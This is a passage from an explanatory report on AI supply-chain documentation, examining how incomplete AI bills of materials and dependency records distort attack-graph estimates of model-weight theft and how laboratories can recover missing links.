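ModSleuth finds only dependencies declared in an official source, so its graph is a lower bound on the actual dependencies. If it finds few for a model, the pipeline may be simple, or the developer may have disclosed very little. A program like this can do much less with closed models. When a chain of dependencies reaches one, as DR Tulu's does with Claude Sonnet 3.7, there may be few public documents left to follow.

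### Scores for 97,940 AIBOMs

ModSleuth needs a lot of computation for each release, while an AIBOM generator can process thousands of models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, which were all those with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million public models. The generator read each model's public repository and produced an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and a score out of 100.

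The score measures how many of a fixed list of fields contain something. For each category *i*, the generator calculates

Sᵢ = (fields present / fields in the category) × Wᵢ

where Wᵢ is the most points the category can earn. It adds up the five results and multiplies the total by a penalty factor. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing fields from a separate "important" group reduce it by 5%.

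| Category | Maximum points | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model-card fields | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These averages add up to 57.0, and penalties bring the mean score down to 54.3.

The four required fields are the name of the format, its version, a serial number and the version of the AIBOM. They describe the AIBOM rather than the model, and the generator can fill them in for any repository, so a full score on them shows only that the generator works. The overall score should therefore not be read as "just over half complete".

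The other categories also award points for very little. A record with the lowest coverage found in every category would get 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% penalty, and 46.6 is the lowest score in the study. The average AIBOM scores less than eight points above that.

A field can also add to the score without containing anything useful. Almost every AIBOM had a model description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) were more than a placeholder.

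Only 39.4% of the AIBOMs named a dataset. The share was 64.9% for models that linked to a research paper and 35.4% for the rest, perhaps because developers who write papers document their work more carefully. A dataset's name is a useful starting point for an attack graph, but it may be ambiguous without a version or hash.

The score gives developers no points for correctly recording a model's parent (the model it was fine-tuned or quantised from), because none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues list is for that information. A field for information about training might have held it, but that field was empty in every AIBOM. Hugging Face lists the parents of many models, and the researchers collected this information with the rest of the metadata.

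This matters most for the models at the top of the ranking. The 269 models with the highest score, 68.7, are mainly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many are quantised copies that third parties redistributed. The parent model is probably the most important dependency of such a copy, since the copy's weights derive almost entirely from it.

Some of the information may be missing because the generator failed to extract it. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs. The program probably didn't recognise the text or didn't copy it into the right field, since it is hard to believe that no developer had written about a model's intended use. Erfan and colleagues accept that the extraction method may have influenced which fields appear. The 19.5% for model-card fields is therefore a better guide to what a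 customer would get from this generator than to how much developers write, which it estimates poorly.

### What an AIBOM is not designed to contain

Even a complete, accurate AIBOM would leave out most of an attack graph. It lists what went into a system but not who can reach each part and how, which an attacker also needs to know.

| Part of the attack graph | Closest entry in an AIBOM | What is still missing |
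|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the system has access controls | Which people and programs can read or change each asset |
| Credentials | None | Where each key is saved and what it opens |
| Compute | The infrastructure that supports the system | Which jobs share a machine and who administers it |
| Copies of weights | A hash of the model file | How many copies exist and where they are |

IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* reports that the G7's security entries record protections such as encryption and access controls. An AIBOM could correctly record that a weight store has access controls even if every training job had a key to it.

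The hash has a similar limit. Identical copies of a file have the same hash, so an analyst can use it to confirm that a file found on an evaluation server is the secret model, but not to find out which servers hold copies.

Under the guidance, documentation should also describe how data flows between a system's components, including outside services and other AI agents. This entry is the one most like the edges of an attack graph. But it covers the finished system in use, so an analyst could learn that a chatbot reads web pages but not which machines prepared its training data.

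In the small pipeline, a perfect AIBOM would record one of the eight links, the one from the data store to the trained model. It would probably also list the third-party package if that ended up in the finished product. The other seven links depend on accounts, keys and network connections inside the laboratory. Both of the thief's paths to the weight store consist entirely of access links, so the AIBOM wouldn't show either in full.

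It is reasonable for these formats to omit the supplier's keys. A customer checking whether a product contains a flawed library doesn't need a list of them, and publishing one would help attackers. Some developers reveal more in their technical reports. The K2 Team, for example, described the job that copies checkpoints to Amazon, but an outsider still can't learn from its report who is able to use the job's credential.

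## How missing records change the ranking, and how to recover them

An analyst could easily leave an evaluation server out of the small pipeline, even if the server holds a full copy of the weights. An AIBOM wouldn't list the copy, and the team that set up the server may think of it as testing equipment. Suppose an attacker on the engineer's laptop has a 0.5 chance of getting into the server and, once there, a 0.9 chance of copying the weights.

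The thief now has a third route to the weights. Two of the three start at the laptop, so the analyst has to treat the two cases separately:

- With the laptop (probability 0.4), the thief gets the weights through the build server with probability 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.264 and through the evaluation server with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.736 × 0.55 = 0.595.
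- Without the laptop (probability 0.6), only the package route remains, and the chance is 0.048.

The total is 0.4 × 0.595 + 0.6 × 0.048 = 0.267, almost twice the 0.134 that the recorded graph gives.

| Component secured | Theft: chance left, recorded graph | Theft: chance left, with the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | 0.267 |
| Engineer's laptop | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Evaluation server | – | 0.134 |
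| Build server | 0 | 0.180 |
| Training cluster | 0 | 0.180 |
| Third-party package | 0.096 | 0.233 |
| Data store | 0.134 | 0.267 |

A laboratory that trusted the recorded graph would secure the build server or the cluster and believe it had closed every route to the weights. The thief's real chance would be 0.18, higher than the 0.134 the laboratory thought it faced before securing anything. The best single repair is now the laptop, followed by a server that isn't on the laboratory's list.

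### Why risk goes up but the ranking can go either way

Each step in the model either works or fails, and adding a missing link can't close a route to the weights that is already open. The full graph therefore has an open route whenever the recorded graph does, and possibly in other cases, so its risk is at least as high. This holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as the added link doesn't change how likely the other steps are to work.

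It also assumes that whatever is missing would help the attacker, but an unrecorded requirement would hinder them. If the build server accepts a change only after a second engineer approves it, and the analyst doesn't know this, the estimate will be too high.

The same argument applies after the laboratory has secured a component, which is why no figure in the table's last column is lower than the one beside it. But the removal test ranks components by R − R₋ᵥ, and adding a missing link can raise both numbers, so their difference can grow or shrink. With the server added, securing the laptop lowers R by 0.219 instead of 0.086, and securing the build server lowers it by 0.087 instead of 0.134.

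The effect of a missing link depends mostly on where it connects. If an attacker could reach the evaluation server only from the training cluster, with the same two probabilities, the risk of theft would rise to just 0.150. The build server and the cluster would still be choke points, and the ranking would stay the same.

An analyst can therefore rely on some findings from an incomplete graph more than others. The finding that tampering has no choke point will hold, because adding missing records won't remove the two separate routes already found. But a single unrecorded route could overturn the finding that theft has a choke point.

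### Tests on incomplete networks

Network researchers have measured how accurate rankings remain when part of a graph is missing, mostly for centrality measures such as degree and betweenness. In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) added and deleted nodes and links at random in random networks. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased. They concluded that researchers should be able to calculate confidence intervals for centrality scores, at least for random networks with random errors. When links were missing, scores were more accurate in sparse networks than in dense ones.

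Real networks are less uniform. In *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, Shvydun (2025) tested 16 centrality measures on 113 real networks, using 1,000 altered versions of each network for each kind of error. With 30% of the links removed at random, the ranking by degree still had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the original, where 1 means the same order. At 0.78, at most 11% of pairs of nodes have changed their relative order. Most betweenness measures did much worse, because removing one link can reroute many shortest paths.

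Shvydun also changed the link weights in five networks by up to 30%. All five measures tested still had an average correlation of at least 0.89 with the original ranking, so missing links changed the rankings more than wrong weights did. The small pipeline is an extreme case, because no change to its eight probabilities removes the build server from the top of the ranking for theft, but one unrecorded server does. Looking for unrecorded links is probably a better use of an analyst's time than refining the probabilities of known ones.

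These results may not fully apply to attack graphs. Most of Shvydun's networks have fewer than 100 nodes, about 44% show which characters appear together in films, and none has directed links. The results also concern centrality, which isn't the same as the removal test.

Martin and Niemeyer (2017), in *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors*, propose a measure that is easier to interpret. They compare the ranking in the observed graph O with the ranking in the true graph H:

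ρ(O, H) = n_c / (n_c + n_d)

Here n_c is the number of node pairs with the same order in both rankings, and n_d is the number with the opposite order. Pairs that tie in either ranking don't count. The result is the chance that, of two randomly chosen nodes, the one that ranks higher in the observed graph is truly more central.

The same count works for the removal test. In the small pipeline, five components appear in both theft rankings, which gives ten pairs. The build server and the cluster tie, the laptop swaps order with each of them, and the other seven pairs keep their order. Leaving out the tie, ρ is 7/9, or 0.78. The top component is still wrong, and the second most critical one is missing from the comparison. A laboratory that can make only one repair needs the top of the ranking to be right, and ρ is a poor guide to that because it averages over all pairs.

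### Gaps that cluster

Most of these experiments remove nodes or links at random. Shvydun points out that this is unrealistic for many networks, citing, for example, countries that don't report their trade and criminals who deceive investigators.

The gaps in AI records aren't random either. A recorded chain of dependencies often stops at a closed model, so everything upstream of that model is missing. Informal copies also leave several related records missing at once. An engineer who copies the weights to a spare machine for a weekend of tests probably won't record the machine, the account that can open it or the job that copied them. An intruder also has a reason to keep any account they create out of the records.

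In the small pipeline, the graph has ten links when it includes the evaluation server, and two of them touch the server. If an analyst lost two links at random, 17 of the 45 possible pairs would break the server's route to the weights. In 16 of those 17 cases, the server would still be in the graph with one link, and an analyst might well ask what else it connects to. When nobody has recorded the server, both links are missing and nothing in the graph would prompt the analyst to ask.

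Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017), in *Network sampling coverage II*, used real networks to test how missing nodes bias network measures. The bias was worse when central nodes were more likely to be missing than when less central ones were. It was especially bad for Bonacich centrality, which, like PageRank, gives a node credit for having important neighbours. A map of AI dependencies that omits what a widely used closed model depends on may be biased in the same way.

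However, *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) found that rankings were more reliable when the missing nodes tended to come from the same community than when they were missing at random. This is plausible, since losing one whole community can leave the order within the others nearly unchanged. The exception was betweenness in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have a very large share of the links. Software and model dependencies have similar hubs, so their betweenness rankings call for extra caution.

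The result is reassuring for somebody who wants a roughly correct ranking of a whole ecosystem, but much less so for a laboratory, because the missing records may include the attacker's best route.

### Four ways to recover missing links

No single method finds every kind of missing link:

| Method | What it can recover | Would it find the evaluation server? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning actual permissions | Access links | Yes, if the scanner covers that machine |
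| Signed records made during training | Data-flow links | Only if the copy went through a recorded job |
| Comparing model weights | Links from a parent model to its descendants | No, but it could identify a copy that somebody had found |
| Asking staff | Informal copies, shared keys, manual steps | Yes, if somebody remembers it and is willing to mention it |

A permission scan starts with what the systems currently allow, which may differ from the written policy. The program lists every person and automated job with an account, works out each one's groups and roles, and checks what those can read or change. It then adds the keys saved on each machine and the network connections firewalls permit. If an account on one machine can open another machine, the program adds an access link between the two to the graph.

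This is the most direct remedy for the small pipeline, where seven of the eight recorded links are access links. Collecting accurate facts is harder than the calculation that follows, which takes little compute. In Sommestad and Sandström's test, scanner errors were a main reason MulVAL wrongly marked some machines as safe. A laboratory would also have to repeat the scan often, because sign-ins can open and close routes during the day.

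A scanner can't check a machine that nobody has added to its targets. The laboratory can look for missing machines by comparing its inventory with independent records, such as network traffic, purchase orders and cloud bills. It can also search its storage for copies of the weights by matching file hashes, but this would miss copies that have been quantised or split into different files.

#### Signed records

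Signed records aim to stop data-flow links from going missing in the first place. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that writes the AIBOM itself, so that nobody has to trust the developer to fill it in honestly. A developer submits a dataset, a model and the training settings. The platform then:

1. Trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment and the settings.
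2. Calculates a hash of every input and output, including the dataset, the finished model and the logs.
3. Puts the hashes in a signed statement that links the inputs to the outputs.
4. Generates an AIBOM in CycloneDX format, signs it, and stores it with the other files.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash. An analyst could also use the hashes to build a graph, adding a data-flow link wherever one job's output has the same hash as another job's input. A checkpoint whose hash changed between two jobs would stand out, which would help against the insider who alters a checkpoint and then forces a restart. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave the automatic linking of AIBOMs to future work.

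In their tests, producing the AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231, so the overhead fell from about 3% to under 0.2% as training time increased. These were small jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing 21.6 terabytes of training data, the amount the K2 Team had, would take about six hours at one gigabyte per second, though a developer could divide the work among many machines.

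The larger drawback is that developers can't run their own code on the platform, because code that ran during training could falsify the record. The prototype supports only TensorFlow, and only classification and regression on tables and images. A frontier laboratory changes its training code constantly, so it would have to vet each change before the platform could accept it.

Vandendriessche and colleagues conclude that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files. The claim is credible for changes made after signing, since any change to a file alters its hash. But in their threat analysis they only argue that the design would resist the classes of attack they consider, and they don't report how often it caught real attackers. They acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would get through. The platform would then sign an accurate record of the model trained on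 that dataset.

The platform also adds new nodes to the attack graph. An attacker who stole its signing key could forge records for any model. The prototype uses Trivy, the scanner that BerriAI blamed for the LiteLLM breach, to check its containers for known flaws. An analyst who installs such a system should add the key and the scanner to the graph, along with everything they can reach.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a signed record for every change to a dataset or model, from data processing to deployment. A verifier could then detect whether stages were skipped or run out of order. To avoid relying on the honesty of the company running the training, Atlas uses trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that isolate a program and can produce a signed statement of which program ran there. Public logs make the records harder to change later.

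Trusted hardware adds more time than AIBoMGen's records do. Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, cites experiments by Chrapek and colleagues in which fine-tuning models like Llama 2 on such hardware took less than 10% longer. For a three-month training run, 10% would be about nine days. Atlas also excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing) from its scope, and the most capable states might use either.

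Laminator uses the same kind of hardware for a narrower purpose, to prove specific claims about a model, such as claims about its training or performance. These proofs would help a customer who doubts a supplier's test scores. But Vandendriessche and colleagues note that Laminator's records use its own format and don't reveal the details of training, so an analyst would get fewer links from them.

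None of these systems would record an engineer copying the finished weights by hand. They are most useful when the laboratory also refuses to run or release any model without a signed record, because that check reveals missing records.

#### Parentage and memory

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting points have very different weights. A program can therefore estimate whether two models are related by comparing their weights. The comparison may not show which model is the parent, and it can't be done if a developer keeps the weights secret, although some methods compare the models' behaviour instead.

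Comparing weights would help with an open model whose card doesn't name its parent. But Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that when one model filters data, converts scanned pages to text or judges outputs for another, it leaves little or no trace in the other model's weights. Even a comparison that never made a mistake would miss many of the ways one model shapes another. In a laboratory, comparing weights might also show that an unlabelled file found on an evaluation server is a quantised copy of the secret model, even though its hash no longer matches.

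Staff can reveal links that scanners cannot detect. An analyst should ask about specific events, such as the last time somebody needed the weights in a hurry, because people may not think of a temporary copy as part of the pipeline. Some will also keep quiet about a shortcut that broke the rules unless the laboratory promises not to punish them.

Interviews take up busy people's time, and the answers go out of date when somebody sets up another server. People also can't report what they don't know. Adhikesaven and colleagues found several dependencies that even the models' developers hadn't known about, so a laboratory shouldn't expect interviews to reconstruct a long chain of outside datasets.

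A laboratory that can use only two of the four methods should probably choose permission scans and interviews if its main concern is theft, because theft in the small pipeline depends entirely on access links. Signed records are more useful against tampering.

### Ranges instead of single scores

Some links will remain uncertain after all of this. The analyst can show that uncertainty by reporting a range for each risk instead of a single number.

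Each extra link can only raise the risk, so finding the range takes two calculations rather than one for every combination of uncertain links. Leaving out all the uncertain links gives the low end, and including them all gives the high end. The same method works for uncertain probabilities, with every one set to its lowest plausible value and then to its highest.

If the analyst isn't sure whether the evaluation server exists, the risk of theft is between 0.134 and 0.267. Securing the build server would leave a risk between 0 and 0.18, while securing the laptop would leave a risk of 0.048 in either case. A cautious laboratory would secure the laptop because the worst-case risk would be much lower.

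A laboratory that prefers to minimise the expected risk needs to estimate the probability q that the server exists. Securing the build server leaves an expected risk of 0.18q, which is more than the 0.048 left by securing the laptop if q is above about 0.27. The laptop is therefore the better choice even if the analyst is 70% sure that the server doesn't exist.

These ranges cover only the links somebody has thought of. To allow for others, Martin and Niemeyer suggest deleting about as many links from the recorded graph as the analyst thinks are already missing, then checking how much the ranking changes. If the ranking stays stable, it may also be close to the ranking in the true graph. This method gave good estimates in many of their tests. Trying to rebuild the true graph by adding random links worked only for the simplest kind of random network.

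An analyst has to test a choke point by adding links rather than deleting them. If every route passes through the build server, every route that remains after a deletion still does. Deleting any one of the small pipeline's eight links either leaves the build server at the top of the theft ranking, sometimes in a tie, or leaves no route to the weights. Deletion tests would therefore support the finding that the build server is a choke point, which the evaluation server overturns.

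Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many records are still missing. Suppose a permission scan finds 40 access links, interviews find 30, and 24 are on both lists. The interviews found 60% of the links that the scan found. If they found the same share of all the links, there are about 50 in total. The two searches found 46 between them, so about four are missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total when the same links are hard for both searches to find, which is likely if the gaps cluster.

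### Which unknown link to check first

An uncertain link is worth checking only if the answer might change what the laboratory does. Suppose the laboratory can secure one component and thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluation server exists. Without checking, it would secure the build server and accept an expected risk of 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. If it checked first, it would secure the laptop when the server exists and the build server when it doesn't, for an expected risk of 0.2 × 0.048 = 0.0096. Checking therefore reduces the expected risk by 0.0264. If losing the weights would cost $100 million, the check is worth $2.64 million, far more than it costs to look for a server.

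In practice, the check could be even more useful, because a laboratory that found the server could delete the copy. That would take almost no effort and would make the build server a choke point again.

If an attacker could reach the server only from the training cluster, its existence would raise the risk of theft from 0.134 to 0.150. The laboratory would secure the build server either way, so finding out whether this server exists wouldn't change the choice of repair. An analyst who examined links in order of how much they might raise the risk could spend a lot of time on checks like this.

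With many uncertain links, the analyst can calculate this value for each one, divide it by the effort of checking it, and start with the highest result. But some links matter only in combination. For example, the link from the laptop to the evaluation server and a copy of the weights on that server are each harmless without the other. A program that considered one missing link at a time would give both a value of zero, so the analyst should look for possible routes.

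For theft, these are the routes that would bypass the build server. Each must start at one of four things an attacker can hold without the build server (the outside attacker's own computer, the laptop, the package or the data store) and end at the cluster or the weight store. Each pair of start and end gives one question, such as whether there is any way to get from the laptop to a copy of the weights. The questions also cover routes through machines that aren't in the graph yet, and a laboratory could put all eight to its staff in an afternoon.

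### Should a complete map exist?

A laboratory that follows this advice produces a document listing its weakest points and the easiest routes to its weights. This document would be very useful to a thief because it would show which machines are worth attacking, and it might reveal the forgotten evaluation server that the thief could otherwise miss.

In the small pipeline, if an engineer kept the map on the laptop, an intruder who read it might have a 0.8 chance of getting into the evaluation server instead of 0.5. That would raise the overall chance of theft from 0.267 to 0.346. A laboratory that draws a map but repairs nothing is therefore worse off if the map leaks.

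The laboratory can reduce the chance of theft to 0.134 by deleting the copy, and close every known route by also securing the build server. A stolen map would then describe routes that no longer exist. Keeping the map secret also hinders less capable thieves more than the attackers who matter most, since a state agency that spends a year inside a network can draw its own map.

Much of the map can also stay private while the public records remain useful. Customers need to know which datasets, models and packages went into a product, but not which laptop holds a key to the build server. Spoczynski and colleagues make controlled disclosure a design requirement of Atlas, so developers can decide who sees their datasets and model components while others can still check where a model came from. The same approach would work for access links.

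Dividing the map among a laboratory's teams is riskier. The team responsible for laptops might know that a laptop can reach the evaluation server, while the evaluation team knows that the server holds the weights. Neither team sees a complete route from the attacker to the weights, so each could reasonably conclude that its part was safe. At least a few people need to see the whole map. They should keep it off ordinary laptops, on a system as well protected as the weights, and include that system as an asset in the graph.
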